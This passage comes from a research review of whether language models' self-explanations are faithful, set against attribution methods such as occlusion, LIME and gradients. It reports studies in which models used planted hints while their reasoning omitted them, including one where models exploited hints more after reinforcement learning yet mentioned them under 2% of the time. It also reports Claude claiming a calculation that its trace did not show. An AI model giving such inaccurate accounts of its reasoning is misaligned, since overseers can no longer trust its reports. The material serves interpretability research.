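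ChatGPT's word scores look like imitation too. The reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only a handful of different scores in each, mostly round numbers such as 0.5. Huang and colleagues think ChatGPT was copying people, who would not rate a word's importance at 0.6423. When they put sample explanations with finer scores in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to reuse those scores. For example, if "the" had 0.163 in a sample, it was likely to get 0.163 in the new review. The researchers had guessed the sample scores themselves, so a copied score doesn't show how ChatGPT treated the word.

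An explanation that imitates human ones can still be right. Madsen and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle access or simulate its own classification while explaining it. Even without doing so, a model that classifies and explains the soccer pair as people do will name "Five" and "ten", and its answer will depend on those words. Claude's written reasoning is also sometimes accurate. When Anthropic asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, it traced the computation and found the intermediate step that Claude described, the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, and Anthropic found no evidence of it in the trace.

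This leaves the third premise, that a model writes its explanation without access to the process that produced its answer. Researchers have tested this by checking whether models' explanations mention known influences on their answers, and whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer could not get.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A researcher can test whether an explanation omits a real influence by adding one to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They gave models questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and added a cue that was not evidence for the answer. In some prompts, for example, the correct option in every worked example had the same letter. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning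 never mentioned them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen extended the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. After reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

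Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. These rates are approximate because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Young classified the same cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

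A keyword search of the same outputs found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

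Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. According to *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models often use a plain answer without mentioning it but are more likely to write out a hint given as an equation. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones on logic puzzles.

These results favour attributions partly because of how the experiments are designed. The researchers know that a hint mattered because the answer changes when they add or remove it, which is the same test that occlusion uses. Occlusion would therefore almost always give the hint a high score if it treated the hint as one unit. A model explaining its answer has to identify the hint without comparing the two answers.

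Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling an explanation unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Every written explanation leaves things out, and an incomplete one can still be true. They reasoned that if a model omits the hint only because its explanations are incomplete, some of them should mention it when many are sampled. They sampled 128 responses per question from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, sampling more explanations barely raised the probability.

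A model can reach the figure of 0.9 even if most of its explanations omit the hint. If it mentions the hint in 13% of its explanations, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. But a user normally reads only one explanation, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from its effect by other routes. Part of the effect went through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) shows how this can happen. The experiment took reasoning written under the influence of an unmentioned hint and added it, sentence by sentence, to a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer, usually gradually rather than at a single sentence. Hinted models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which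 suggests that they reconsidered less. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack.

The sentences in such a chain of thought therefore contribute to the answer. But the explanation is incomplete because it omits the hint, which readers need to know about to understand why the model chose that option. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

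### What a model knows about itself

A model that omits a hint might still have information about itself that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by having models predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount…". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to reply at once, without reasoning in writing.

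Before fine-tuning, the models did poorly, about as well as always guessing the most common response. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If the examples contained all the useful information about Llama, GPT-4o, the stronger model, should have done at least as well. But on new tasks Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time and levelled off at about 35% with more data. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6%.

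Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%). This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself. They suggest that a model may simulate its response internally and then identify the property it was asked about.

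This is evidence against the claim that a model has no access to the process behind its answers. But the models were predicting their outputs, and an explanation has to give the reasons for them. The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama's answers would change in response to hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Mayne and colleagues later tested whether self-knowledge helps models explain their answers in words.

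A model may be able to report only some of its computation. Anthropic has found a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a particular word, that play a special role in its processing. It compares them to the brain activity that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning, as opposed to activity they are unaware of. If the comparison holds, Claude's self-explanations might be accurate about some steps and guesswork about others.

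### Training models to explain their computations

If models can learn to predict their own outputs, they might also learn to predict what an attribution method would find. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, then removed it and recorded whether and how Qwen's answer changed. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of Qwen to predict these results from the question and the hint.

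| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Fully correct about removing the hint | Fully correct about changing an internal activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

An explainer was fully correct only if it predicted both whether the output would change and what it would change to. The last column comes from a harder task, in which the researchers replaced one of Qwen's internal activations with one from a different sentence.

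The untrained model's errors resemble those in the earlier hint experiments. Removing the hint changed the answer on roughly half of the questions, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. So a model that explains its answer poorly when asked may still be able to learn the correct explanation.

Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. The copy's outputs then differed from the original's, so its explanations are not strictly self-explanations. Huang's caveat about changed prompts applies here to changed weights. The explainer also did not need to be a copy of the model it explained. In a third task, describing what activates the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B (76.2). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best. The researchers attribute the advantage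 to similar internal representations, which a closely related model can share and a more capable model may lack.

Li and colleagues' method weakens the argument from access, but it doesn't make attributions unnecessary. Qwen learned to report the effect of a hint because they had first removed the hint from thousands of questions and rerun the model. For high-stakes uses, they recommend checking such reports with more rigorous methods, including experiments that change the input and observe what the model does.

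## Testing an explanation by deleting the words it names

If an explanation names the words behind an answer, deleting those words should change the answer, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Most comparisons of attributions with self-explanations check one or both predictions. A researcher needs only a list of words and the model's output, so the same tests work for an explanation from any source.

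### Five measures on one review

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, gave the two predictions their usual names. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the label the model originally chose, *R* the rationale and *x* \ *R* the text without it. Then

- comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* \ *R*)
- sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R*)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite its name, sufficiency measures the probability lost when the model sees only the rationale. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the words that supposedly led to its answer.

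Suppose that a model labels the review "a moving, funny film" positive, and that an explanation ranks the words in the order moving, funny, film, a. The table gives invented probabilities of "positive":

| Top-ranked words | Text without them | Probability | Only those words | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a moving, funny film | 0.95 | (empty) | 0.45 |
| 1 | a funny film | 0.85 | moving | 0.80 |
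| 2 | a film | 0.40 | moving, funny | 0.90 |
| 3 | a | 0.45 | moving, funny film | 0.95 |
| 4 | (empty) | 0.45 | a moving, funny film | 0.95 |

The rationale [moving, funny] has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, both good scores. Deleting it also flips the label, since 0.40 is below one half. The flip rate is the share of examples in a dataset where this happens:

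flip rate = (number of examples whose label changes) / (number of examples)

Counting label flips does not require probabilities, so it can be used with models that return only text, but it misses any change too small to flip the label. For example, deleting "moving" alone lowers the probability by 0.10 and would not count. A flip rate near zero can also simply mean that the model gives almost every input the same label.

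Another measure is the fraction of words that a researcher must delete, in order of rank, before the label flips. For this review it is 2/4 = 0.5. Lower is better, and a text whose label never flips counts as 1.

A deletion curve plots the probability against the share of the text deleted, and a good ranking makes it fall early. Walker and Ewetz drew such curves for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by replacing one prompt sentence after another with end-of-sequence tokens. They counted a smaller area under the curve as more faithful. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, reduce the curve for a text of *L* words to one number, the average comprehensiveness over all its points:

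κ = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σ [ *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *l* words) ], with *l* running from 0 to *L*

For the review, κ = (0 + 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.33. Deleting the words in the reverse order gives 0.14, so this explanation puts the influential words first.

### Redundant words, joint words and long lists

Zhou and Shah point to the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Any one of the three adjectives is enough for a positive label, so deleting one changes nothing. Suppose that for a shorter version, "great, superb", the probability of "positive" is 0.95 if at least one of the words is present and 0.50 if neither is. Deleting "great" leaves the probability at 0.95, so the rationale [great] has a comprehensiveness of zero, as if the word had no influence, although the model would give the same answer from that word alone.

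The soccer pair has the opposite structure, because the contradiction needs both "Five" and "ten". Suppose that its probability is 0.95 for the full pair and 0.10 without "ten", whether or not "Five" is there. Suppose also that it is 0.60 when only the two numbers remain and 0.35 when only "ten" does. These invented figures give:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
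|---|---|---|
| [great] | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| [great, superb] | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| [ten] | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| [Five, ten] | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Comprehensiveness shows that "superb" is missing from the first rationale but not that "Five" is missing from the third. Sufficiency detects the missing "Five" but not the missing "superb", so a study should report both measures. Fayyaz and colleagues reported only the flip rate, which misses the same kind of omission as comprehensiveness.

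An explanation can also score well by naming more words. If it listed all four words of "a moving, funny film", deleting them would flip the label and its sufficiency would be a perfect 0, even though it singled out no word. Fayyaz and colleagues found that masking the whole input flipped 81% of the labels from a Llama-3-8B model they had fine-tuned on e-SNLI, while masking as many random words as the human rationale contained flipped 28%. They therefore capped every method at the length of the human rationale for each example. DeYoung and colleagues instead used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset.

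### Unnatural text

Deleting a word can change the output only because it damages the text, as Bastings and Filippova warned. A large language model's output may also stay the same when it should change. Huang and colleagues deleted words one at a time from the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". ChatGPT gave the full review a score of 0.90 and still gave 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. The researchers suspect that it inferred the missing words and treated the gaps as typing errors. Without an instruction to guess, it sometimes refused to classify such fragments.

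A researcher can remove a word by deleting it, setting its embedding to zero, replacing it with a mask token, or stopping the rest of the text from attending to it, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares deletion with infill, which fills the gaps with words from other examples. In its illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72 after deletion and 0.61 after infill. The two words thus preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal under deletion and 39% under infill.

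Basu and Chakraborty judged each rationale by its win rate, the share of 50 random word sets of the same size that it beat. They tested seven models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. On e-SNLI, rationales from Llama-3.2's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill, so they looked good on the first test and worse than chance on the second. For Qwen 2.5, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, Llama-3.2's win rate was higher under infill, at 91.8% compared with 71.3% under deletion.

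One way to answer the objection is to replace words with natural text instead of deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a separate model to rewrite the words an attribution highlights. On average, across edits of 10% to 50% of the words, the rewritten texts stayed close to the kind of text the tested model was trained on.

A replacement adds its own meaning, so the result depends on which one the researcher picks. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models choose a financial advisor for a client and name the three client details that influenced the choice most. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, substituting a very different value for the first, second or third detail changed the choice in 62%, 44% and 32% of runs, respectively. Marking the detail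 as unknown changed the choice in 53%, 34% and 25% of runs, so the three details ranked in the same order under both methods.

In a second task, the models rated how risky a prompt was. Replacing a risky passage with another of the same kind changed the rating in 31%, 33% and 31% of runs, so the earlier order disappeared. This is reasonable, since the supposed reason for the rating was still in the text, and it shows that each kind of replacement tests a different claim.

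A developer can also train the model on altered text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the attribution scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a set tolerance, and that the model have been trained on inputs altered in those ways. This works for a model built with the test in mind, but Basu and Chakraborty argue that fine-tuning an existing model for the purpose is less useful to an auditor, who wants to know about the model in use.

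The easiest safeguard is to compare each rationale with random words, since deleting random words damages the text too. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) recommends this for texts from an unfamiliar domain, where raw scores can mislead, but they can also mislead on familiar text. On e-SNLI, using an older type of model, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.437 for LIME, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. Attention was only slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness, and it was worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

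In deletion tests, Basu and Chakraborty found that rationales did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. They also applied the test to steps of written reasoning. On a set of commonsense questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a high comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, because deleting almost any steps would have damaged the answer.

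Random comparisons do not fully solve the problem, because Llama-3.2's results on e-SNLI conflict even with them included. A finding that holds under two kinds of removal, as Qwen's did, deserves more confidence than one from deletion alone.

### The advantage of occlusion

Occlusion scores each word by deleting it and measuring the drop in the predicted label's probability. A test that deletes the top-ranked word and checks whether the label flips repeats this experiment, and Zhou and Shah showed that no method can therefore beat occlusion on it. With two labels, if deleting at least one of the words on its own flips the label, deleting the word that causes the largest drop must flip it. Occlusion is also unbeatable on a test that correlates each word's score with the drop from deleting that word.

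Zhou and Shah compared the methods on film reviews, using RoBERTa, a small language model that predates ChatGPT:

| Method | Labels flipped by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before a flip | Average comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 0.509 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.525 |
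| Gradient saliency | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.327 |
| Direct search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.740 |
| Random scores | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.218 |

Occlusion scores best only when the test deletes a single word. On the other two measures it scores below LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, probably because it never measures the effect of removing several words together.

The row for direct search comes from an argument by Zhou and Shah that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, one might as well search for the ranking that scores best on them. The risk is that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. To check for this, they randomised the review labels, added a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" to match each new label, and retrained the model so that it had to rely on the added word. The search always found that word, as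 did LIME and occlusion.

When they added whole sentences instead, the search ranked 67% of the added words at the top, slightly fewer than gradient saliency (70%), which had the lowest comprehensiveness of any method. A high score on a deletion test is therefore evidence that the words mattered, but the method with the higher score may not be the more accurate one.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have an advantage over self-explanations in deletion tests because they run the model on texts with missing words before the test begins, while a model writes its explanation without trying any deletions. Occlusion arguably deserves this advantage when the goal is to find which inputs changed the output, since it measures exactly that, but the advantage still makes the comparison uneven. Self-explanations compare more evenly with gradient methods, which don't try deletions either.

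### How many words, and in what order

The RoBERTa results also show that the ranking of methods can depend on how many words are deleted. Occlusion did better than LIME when one word was deleted, but LIME needed far fewer deletions to flip a label. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged their scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages over a similar range.

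Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, instead of using a cut-off. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) showed that this favours methods with high scores overall. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the test keeps an average of 3 words for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the first will usually look better on sufficiency.

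Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score *s*ᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that

(1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ^α = π

where *m* is the number of words and π is the share of them to keep. They repeat the test for values of π from 0 to 1. With this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Order matters because the effect of deleting the third word depends on which two were deleted before it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* therefore measures the effect of removing the most influential words first and, separately, the least influential first. A self-explanation that is a plain list of words may have no order, and when ChatGPT scored words, it gave so many the same score that Huang's group had to break ties at random. Without a ranking, a researcher can still compute comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the flip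 rate for the whole list, but not a deletion curve.

### The case against deletion tests for self-explanations

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that deletion tests and similar methods are unsuitable for self-explanations. They argue that the assumptions behind such tests do not hold for language models, because answers vary between runs, small changes in form can alter a prediction, and a model may ignore its input.

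A label that changes after a deletion might have changed anyway, or it might have changed because the deletion altered the text's form rather than its content. Even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower accuracy.

Some models still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed, or answer questions when the input lacks the necessary information. Altered text can also cause a model to refuse. If a language model wrote the alterations, they may contain patterns that the tested model recognises and favours, so it could pass the test without the result showing what drove its answer.

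Herrewijnen and colleagues ask researchers not to treat single runs as conclusive, to measure sensitivity to the prompt separately, and to check whether the model is using the input at all. They also want the field to judge explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest three uses:

- A model can put the output of a more faithful method into plain language for people without technical training, with a check that it has not added or distorted anything.
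- It can supply arguments for a person to weigh, such as the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and leave the decision to the doctor.
- Several models can argue for different views, so that a group considers more options before deciding.

To test actionability, researchers could compare the accuracy, speed and workload of people who decide with and without the explanations.

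Explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness under this proposal. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they present actionability as an addition to faithfulness. The doctor is a partial exception, since a doctor can check clinical arguments against the patient's records, whatever led the model to produce them. But a developer who wants to correct a model's error needs to know what caused it. The paper offers no new measure of faithfulness and reports no experiments.

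Better controls can address much of the criticism of deletion tests. Pawar and colleagues ran every altered input three times to allow for random variation. Researchers can also delete random words to measure how often a label flips merely because the text has changed form.

If a model ignores its input, the test may be working as it should. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that when a prediction survives deleting the words an explanation credits, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But the prediction can also survive because the words are redundant, as with "great, superb", where deleting one word changes nothing. Running the model on an empty text separates the two cases. If the model is still confident that the review is positive, it was not using the words. If its confidence drops to 0.50, the deleted word may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

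Most of the objections concern the model and the altered text rather than the source of the explanation, so they apply equally to testing an attribution for the same model. They are reasons to distrust small differences between methods, but not to exempt self-explanations from the test.

Free-text explanations are harder to test because they may not name any words to delete. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) extended sufficiency to free text in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. They had the model generate alternative inputs based on its explanation, then measured whether the explanation contained enough information to account for the output. The explanations were generally insufficient. The results agreed with those from targeted changes to the input where both tests were possible. They also proved that sufficiency can change with the distribution of inputs, so researchers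 have to state which alternatives the test covers.

With such controls, this type of test can still find specific faults in recent models' explanations. In 57.6% of the advisor recommendations that Pawar and colleagues examined, changing at least one detail the model had not named altered its choice more often than changing the least influential detail it had named. That figure probably overstates the problem, because each client profile had 15 unnamed details, and with only three runs for each, one of them could easily appear more influential by chance.

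## Experiments that compare the two on the same model

Deletion tests of both kinds of explanation for the same model's answers give conflicting results. Some experiments favour attributions by a wide margin, some find no clear difference, and one finds that self-explanations identify the most decisive words sooner. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

### The main evidence for attributions

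The strongest case for attributions among small open models comes from Fayyaz and colleagues, who tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets with human rationales. They used 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 300 claims from FEVER, where the model decides whether a passage of evidence supports or refutes each claim. The third dataset, MedicalBios, has roughly 100 short biographies, and the model decides whether each person is a psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist or physician.

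For each text, they collected four rationales for the model's predicted label. For the prompted rationale, they asked the model for the *k* most important words, where *k* was the number of words in the human rationale. The other three came from attention weights, gradient saliency and Input×Gradient, calculated for the label word in the model's answer. They masked each rationale in turn and recorded the flip rate. For comparison, they also masked random words, the human rationale and the whole input.

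The off-the-shelf models were too poor at two of the tasks for this comparison to work. On e-SNLI they were right 31% to 38% of the time, which is about chance, and Llama-2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. Masking the whole input changed none of the 300 labels from Mistral or Llama-2, so the near-zero flip rates for these two models don't show which method is better.

In the FEVER results before fine-tuning, masking the prompted words, the human rationale or the entire text gave the same flip rate for each model: 1.7% for Mistral, 0% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Llama-3. Masking random words gave higher rates of 12.2%, 3.3% and 12.7%, respectively. Random words can't contain more evidence than the whole text, so the extra flips probably come from damage to the text, or from some difference in how the researchers masked it.

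Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on each task, using 5,000 labelled examples without any rationales, and repeated the test. The flip rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Model | Prompting | Attention | Saliency | Input×Gradient | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 43.7 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-2-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
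| e-SNLI | Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 7.3 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| FEVER | Llama-2-7B | 8.3 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| FEVER | Llama-3-8B | 11.3 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
| MedicalBios | Mistral-7B | 8.8 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
| MedicalBios | Llama-2-7B | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| MedicalBios | Llama-3-8B | 16.1 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

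The best of the three attribution methods beat prompting in all nine rows. Choosing the best method after seeing the results would normally bias the comparison toward attribution, but Input×Gradient alone also beat prompting in every row. Attention lost to prompting twice, on e-SNLI with Llama-2 and on MedicalBios with Llama-3, and tied with it twice. Saliency lost once. The paper's claim that attributions were more faithful in all cases is therefore true only of Input×Gradient.

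The size of the advantage varies widely. On e-SNLI with Mistral, saliency changed 150 labels and prompting changed 49, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With Llama-3 on FEVER, the best attribution method was ahead by eight claims out of 300. On MedicalBios it was ahead by about three biographies with each of the two Llama models, which a different sample could easily reverse. Most of the evidence for the advantage comes from e-SNLI.

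### Results without fine-tuning

Fayyaz and colleagues consider the results after fine-tuning more reliable because the models no longer favour one label. That is a good reason to prefer those results on e-SNLI and FEVER, but the off-the-shelf models didn't have this problem on MedicalBios. They already labelled 83% to 90% of the biographies correctly, and masking all the words changed most of their labels.

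On these biographies, the best attribution method outperformed prompting for two of the three off-the-shelf models, by 30.3% to 19.3% for Mistral and by 37.4% to 20.6% for Llama-2. For Llama-3, the newest of the three, prompting did better by 36.9% to 28.8%, a difference of about nine biographies.

Fine-tuning made this test less sensitive. For Llama-3, masking the prompted words flipped 36.9% of predictions before fine-tuning and 16.1% after. For the human rationale, the rate fell from 40.5% to 22.3%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models learned additional cues from the training examples and could use them when the main words were masked. A fine-tuned model that recognises a surgeon from many small cues will keep its answer when "surgical" and "training" are masked, even if those words mattered.

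Fine-tuning also changes which model the comparison is about. Results from the fine-tuned models are more relevant to someone who trains a model to sort medical records than to someone who uses a chatbot as it comes. For the chatbot user, MedicalBios is the most relevant part of the experiment, and two of its results favor attribution while one favors prompting.

### When the model's words do worse than random ones

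On e-SNLI after fine-tuning, the words that Mistral named flipped 16.3% of the labels, while random words flipped 27.0%. For Llama-3, the figures were 22.3% and 28.3%. A rationale that only missed the important words should flip about as many labels as random words do, so something else must have lowered these scores.

One possibility is that prompting masked fewer words. The limit of *k* words was a maximum, so a model could return fewer. Fayyaz and colleagues mention that models sometimes returned the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text and so could not be masked. For the soccer pair, Mistral returned two phrases, [Five children, ten children], instead of single words. An attribution method scores every word in the text, so the researcher can take as many as needed. The paper does not report how many words each method masked, so the size of this effect is unknown.

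A model can also do worse than chance with the full number of words if it prefers the wrong kind. The soccer pair has 13 words. If the model's answer depends on the two numbers, masking two random words hits at least one of them with probability

1 − (11/13 × 10/12) = 0.29

Llama-3's list for this pair was [children, playing], which includes no number. Words that describe the topic of both sentences are a natural answer when the prompt asks for the words "most relevant to understanding the relationship", but masking them often leaves the relationship unchanged.

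Fine-tuning may have made the lists worse. It trained the models to give a single label for each of 5,000 examples, not to produce good lists of words. On e-SNLI, the overlap between Llama-3's lists and the human rationales fell from 43 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to the 27 for random words. Fayyaz and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that attributions draw on the model's internal process and prompting does not. But some of the gap may exist because fine-tuning made the model worse at answering anything but the classification question.

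A simple control that masks as many random words in each text as the model named there would distinguish between these explanations. If prompting still did worse than random, the model's choice of words would be the cause. Until someone reports that control, the 34-point gap for Mistral shows that its prompted rationales were bad, but it probably overstates how much worse self-explanations are in general. Llama-2's result on e-SNLI is a better guide. Its prompted words beat random ones by about six points, and saliency still beat prompting by about 14.

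### ChatGPT against LIME and occlusion

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores with occlusion and LIME on 100 sentences from film reviews and found that none of the three was clearly better.

| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels flipped by top word | Share of words deleted before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% |
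| Explanation first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% |
| Explanation first | Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% |
| Answer first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |
| Answer first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| Answer first | Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |

Deleting the word that occlusion ranked highest flipped the most labels, as expected, since occlusion also ranks words by deleting them. Self-explanations matched or beat LIME on comprehensiveness and were slightly worse on sufficiency. The test used 100 sentences, so a difference of two percentage points is two sentences.

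Huang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to list the most important words, about a fifth of each sentence, and cut the other explanations to the same length. LIME then had the highest comprehensiveness in both orders (0.17 and 0.18, against 0.10 and 0.11 for the lists), while the lists had the best (lowest) sufficiency (0.27 and 0.25, against 0.28 and 0.26 for LIME). These results favour LIME slightly at best. LIME was also slow, taking an average of 183 runs and about 20 minutes per explanation.

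This result doesn't show that the three methods are equally faithful. They often gave different words for the same sentence, so they can't all have found the most important ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that either the tests could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods were mediocre and a much better explanation exists that none of them found.

The evidence favours the first. Every measure depended on ChatGPT's rounded confidence. The same kind of test clearly separated the methods on RoBERTa, where Zhou and Shah had the model's actual probabilities. Occlusion scores based on a confidence that rarely changes also give a poor picture of what occlusion can do.

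### Food recalls and film reviews

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found no advantage for attributions, even though the researchers had full access to the models. It tested two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3-8B, all without fine-tuning. The models classified 200 food recall notices by type of hazard and 200 short extracts from film reviews by sentiment.

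After the model had answered, the researchers asked it in the same conversation which phrase had most influenced its assessment. They compared the reply with three attribution methods: Input×Gradient, attention multiplied by its gradient, and their own method, which estimates how the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output. They then masked a fifth of the tokens at a time and checked whether the label changed, once starting with the most important tokens and once with the least important.

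On the food recalls, masking tokens in order of importance changed the labels early for every kind of explanation. Self-explanations, human rationales and the researchers' own gradient method did best overall. On the film reviews, human rationales and edits written by the model did best for the two larger models, and the other explanations were about equal. Randl and colleagues concluded that attributions were no more faithful than self-explanations.

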